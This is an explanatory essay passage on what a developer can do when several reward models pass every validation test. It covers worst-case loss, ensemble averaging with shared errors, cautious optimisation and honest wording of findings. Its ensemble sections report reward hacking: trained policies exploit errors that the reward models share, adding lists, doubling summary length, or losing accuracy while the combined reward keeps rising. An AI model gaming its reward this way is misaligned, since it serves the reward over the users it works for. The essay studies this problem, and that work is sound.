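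Benchmark designers often avoid contested questions. *RewardBench 2* tests correctness partly because preferences are subjective, and its safety questions leave out areas where users may disagree about what a model should do. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they provide little evidence of how a learned reward ranks answers when people disagree.

*RMGAP* (2026) instead states the preference in the prompt, so the right answer depends on what that particular user wants. It also rewords the prompts to check whether the reward model's rankings stay the same. A model that passes can follow a stated preference, but most users don't state theirs.

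When the prompt doesn't indicate whether the user wants a brief or detailed answer, a reward that always favours brief answers gets the maximum score of 70% and fails the same 30% of people every time. Reporting scores separately for people who prefer brief and detailed answers would reveal this. The developer would still have to decide, on grounds other than accuracy, whether to follow the majority, have the assistant ask, or train separate rewards.

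## What to do when several rewards pass every test

A developer who follows the eight steps may well find that more than one reward passes, because even unlimited data can leave many rewards possible. She may be tempted to keep only the one with the best score. Beven describes how the geophysicist Frank Press resisted a similar temptation in 1968. Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior and compared them with the planet's mass, its 97 known periods of vibration and the travel times of earthquake waves, among other things. Six models passed every test, and the standard model of the time failed. Press dropped three as implausible. One further assumption would have left a single model, but he noted that it was "not founded in either theory or experiment".

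### Keeping every acceptable model

Beven's method, generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE), keeps every version of a model that passes its test. A hydrologist first sets limits of acceptability around each measurement. The limits allow for errors in the instruments and rainfall data, and for mismatches of scale, such as that between a model's average soil moisture over several metres and a reading at one point. She then runs the model with thousands of random combinations of parameter values. She gives zero weight to any version that falls outside the limits, and gives the others more weight the closer they come to the measurements.

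Suppose a gauge measures a flow of 100 cubic metres a second, and the limits are 80 and 130. Under the simplest weighting, a version of the model that gives 100 gets a weight of 1, versions that give 90 or 115 get 0.5, and one that gives 140 gets 0. The hydrologist combines the weights from all the measurements and predicts with every version that stayed within the limits. If three such versions, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, predict flood peaks of 300, 340 and 420, the weighted average is 336, but a town planning a flood wall also needs to know that one version predicts 420.

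Sometimes no candidate passes every test. Beven mentions a model of a river catchment that failed 10 of 13 limits with every set of parameters. He also mentions modelling of algae in a Dutch lake, where no version of the simplest model passed until the modellers widened their limits by 50%. He suggests that modellers may learn more when they have to reject every candidate, because this reveals a fault in the concept, the model or the data. A developer who lowers her minimum scores until some reward passes hides that fault, unless she also reports the original minimums.

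Critics object that GLUE's weights and limits are subjective. The weights aren't true probabilities, so 90% ranges for future floods need not contain the real flood 90% of the time. Beven replies that formal statistics can supply such probabilities only by assuming that the model's structure is correct and its errors follow a simple pattern. In a standard formula, a model's likelihood is proportional to its error variance raised to the power −T/2, where T is the number of measurements. With 1,000 measurements, a model is about 145 times as likely as a rival whose error variance is 1% higher (1.01⁵⁰⁰). That ratio would be reasonable if one of the models were exactly right, but if both are wrong, the 1% difference may come from a quirk of that year's rainfall.

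Beven adds that modellers can use formal likelihoods within GLUE where the assumptions hold, and that explicit limits are open to discussion. But he concedes that the limits are hard to set objectively. In *Reply to ‘The emergence of a new kind of relativism’*, Beven (2004) goes further, concluding that environmental modelling necessarily depends on who does it. The dispute went on for years, with Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2012) still elaborating their critique of the method in *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al*. Beven shows that the alternative has questionable assumptions too, but that doesn't make the limits any less arbitrary. A modeller can at least repeat the analysis with tighter and looser limits and report which conclusions change.

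### Choosing with the use in mind

Lazzati and Metelli also keep every candidate, but they don't weight them. They call the set of all rewards consistent with the available evidence the feasible set. Each demonstration or comparison rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains whatever is left. For a given use, they define a loss L(r, x), which is how much worse the choice x is than the best possible choice if r is the true reward. They then recommend the choice that minimises

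worst-case loss of x = the largest L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

Suppose a student asks an assistant for help with a homework problem, and two rewards have passed every test. One gives high scores for getting the homework done and the other for learning. The assistant can do three things.

| Action | Score, homework done | Score, learning | Loss if the first reward is right | Loss if the second is right | Worst-case loss |
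|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the full solution | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Give only a hint | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Work through a similar problem | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Working through a similar problem loses at most 3 under either reward, though it is the best action under neither. Tossing a coin between the solution and the hint would lose 5 on average under either reward. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Doing that here risks a loss of 10.

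They call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. It is 3 in the example. If the developer only wanted to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, and both rewards did so, the same feedback would have an uninformativeness of 0.

Lazzati and Metelli tried this on a simulated road with a ball, a square and a triangle in its lanes. An invented person, Alice, attached a value to each object, and the task was to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the feasible set allowed values from −0.62 to 1.02. The method's estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

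These guarantees assume that the true reward is in the feasible set, and are of little use if the set includes extreme rewards. When outcome X became 51% likely in the earlier example, such rewards would give both the safe and the risky action an unlimited worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 per step. Someone has to choose that range, and the choice can matter as much as the limits in GLUE.

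The losses also need a common scale. Multiplying all the learning reward's scores by 10 wouldn't change how it ranks the actions, but it would make the hint the action with the smallest worst-case loss (10, versus 30 for the similar problem). The Bradley-Terry formula sets the scale by how consistently people choose, which is a doubtful measure of how much they care.

### Gathering feedback where the survivors disagree

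If the developer can collect more evidence, the most direct response is to ask people about a case on which the surviving rewards disagree. The developer could ask students to compare the full solution with the hint. If the score gap is 10 under either reward, then by the Bradley-Terry formula one answer would be almost enough to show which reward fits the students' choices. But a student with a deadline tonight may choose the solution and regret it before the exam, so the developer would still have to decide which preference to count.

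She should also pick disagreements that matter for the intended use. If the two rewards also disagree about emoji, settling that disagreement would shrink the feasible set but leave the worst-case loss at 3.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) tested this approach in simulations with 50 different true rewards. At each of ten steps, the program requested the demonstration or comparison that would leave the smallest feasible set. Using both kinds of feedback led to lower worst-case losses in new environments than using demonstrations alone, and did so in fewer steps than using comparisons alone.

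Results for language reward models are less encouraging. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who used disagreement among several reward models to choose new training comparisons. This worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too alike because they shared a base model. If all the models make the same mistake, a developer can't find it by looking for disagreement.

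### Averaging and shared errors

Averaging works well when the rewards that pass every test are noisy versions of the same reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if reward models' errors have no systematic bias, training a policy on the models' average approaches the result of training on the true reward as more models are added. The policy can still exploit errors that the models share.

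The benefit depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. For J models whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab give

variance of the average's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. In one test, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The real figure may be higher, because the test used another AI judge to measure quality, and that judge's mistakes look like an error shared by all four models.

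In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. All 25 had similar accuracy. The researchers then used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, and used a larger one to compare the chosen summaries with the starting model's.

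| Reward used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Average of five built on the same base model | 87.3% |
| Average of five built on different base models | 90% |

More varied ensembles were better, but they still shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the average of five reward models with different base models, and the proportion of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained a policy for factual accuracy instead, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. They suggest that reward models disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way to answers far outside it.

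A newer experiment had a similar result. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of several evaluator models instead of known answers. Accuracy improved at first, but later it fell while the combined reward kept rising, as also happened with one evaluator.

The developer can't find a shared error by studying the scores more closely. Suppose every model in an ensemble gives lists 2 points too many. The models would give the same scores if they were correct and people really valued lists 2 points more. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that only outside evidence or further assumptions can reveal such an error. A check against known answers is one example of outside evidence.

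More elaborate ways of combining scores don't solve the problem either. Afrin and Shihab compared six methods, each using up to five judges to choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and no other method was clearly better or worse. The test was small (120 problems) and the model that wrote the answers was weak, so this is only modest evidence that the plain average is hard to beat.

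Averaging is harder to justify when the remaining rewards represent different values. In the homework example, equal weights favour the similar problem, with an average score of 7. If the developer gives the first reward a weight of 80%, the full solution scores higher, with an average of 8. That weight is sensible if she has good evidence for it. But if it only reflects how many of her reward models resemble the first reward, her decision about whether students should learn rests on the training those models share.

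### Acting cautiously or narrowing the use

Acting on the worst case doesn't require weighting the rewards, so it suits decisions where a large loss is much worse than a small one and the developer can't say which reward is more likely to be correct. It can be too cautious, because one implausible reward that passed every test may determine the choice.

Banerjee and colleagues developed a less extreme form of caution for policy training. Their method penalises a policy more for moving towards answers whose scores vary more across reward models. With a penalty strength of 1, a score of 2 with a variance of 1 multiplies an answer's starting weight by about 7.4, while the same score with a variance of 4 multiplies it by only 1.6. In a simulated choice between three options, ordinary optimisation did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, and the cautious version did worse 0.15% of the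 time. The cautious version gains less when the scores are accurate. The method also assumes that errors are independent noise. If ten reward models all overrate lists, their scores for lists may vary little, and the method will then penalise the policy least for moving towards lists.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble has the same weakness and a technical one. A reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to its scores for all answers to one question, so a member with a low constant could supply the lowest score for every answer. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training the two scores in each pair to sum to roughly zero. Even so, the minimum generally did worse than their other ways of combining scores.

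Narrowing the permitted use means relying on the reward only where all the rewards that passed the tests agree. The homework assistant could use either reward to choose between two complete solutions, and ask the student when the choice is between a solution and a hint. This works if the assistant can tell which kind of choice it faces. It is poorly suited to policy training, because training can move the policy's answers outside the range where the rewards agree.

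Agreement among the surviving rewards is also stronger evidence when their errors differ. Suppose two reward models each misjudge 10% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of pairs and misjudge 1.2% of those. If they make the same errors, they agree on every pair and still misjudge 10%.

### Wording the finding

Writing "we validated the reward model" implies that only one reward passed the tests. If several passed, an evaluator can report as findings only the claims that hold under all of them, and should give a range or list the alternatives for everything else. In the road example, reporting only the estimate of 0.2 would suggest that Alice prefers steering right. But the range runs from −0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence is consistent with her preferring either direction.

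When reward models that pass every test disagree, the number on each side doesn't give the probability that either side is right. If nine of ten score brief answers higher, it doesn't follow that people probably prefer brief answers, because all nine may have inherited that preference from the same base model.

For the homework assistant, a suitable finding might read:

> Two rewards passed all our tests. Both rank correct solutions above incorrect ones in at least 95% of test pairs. They disagree about whether to give a student a solution or a hint, and our evidence doesn't favour either. If either is right, working through a similar problem instead loses at most 3 points on a 10-point scale. We did not test a reward for flattery, and we did not train a policy on either reward.

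The limit of 3 points applies only if one of the two rewards is right. If students mainly value flattery, the loss could be larger. According to the finding, the developer also needs new tests before she trains a policy on either reward.
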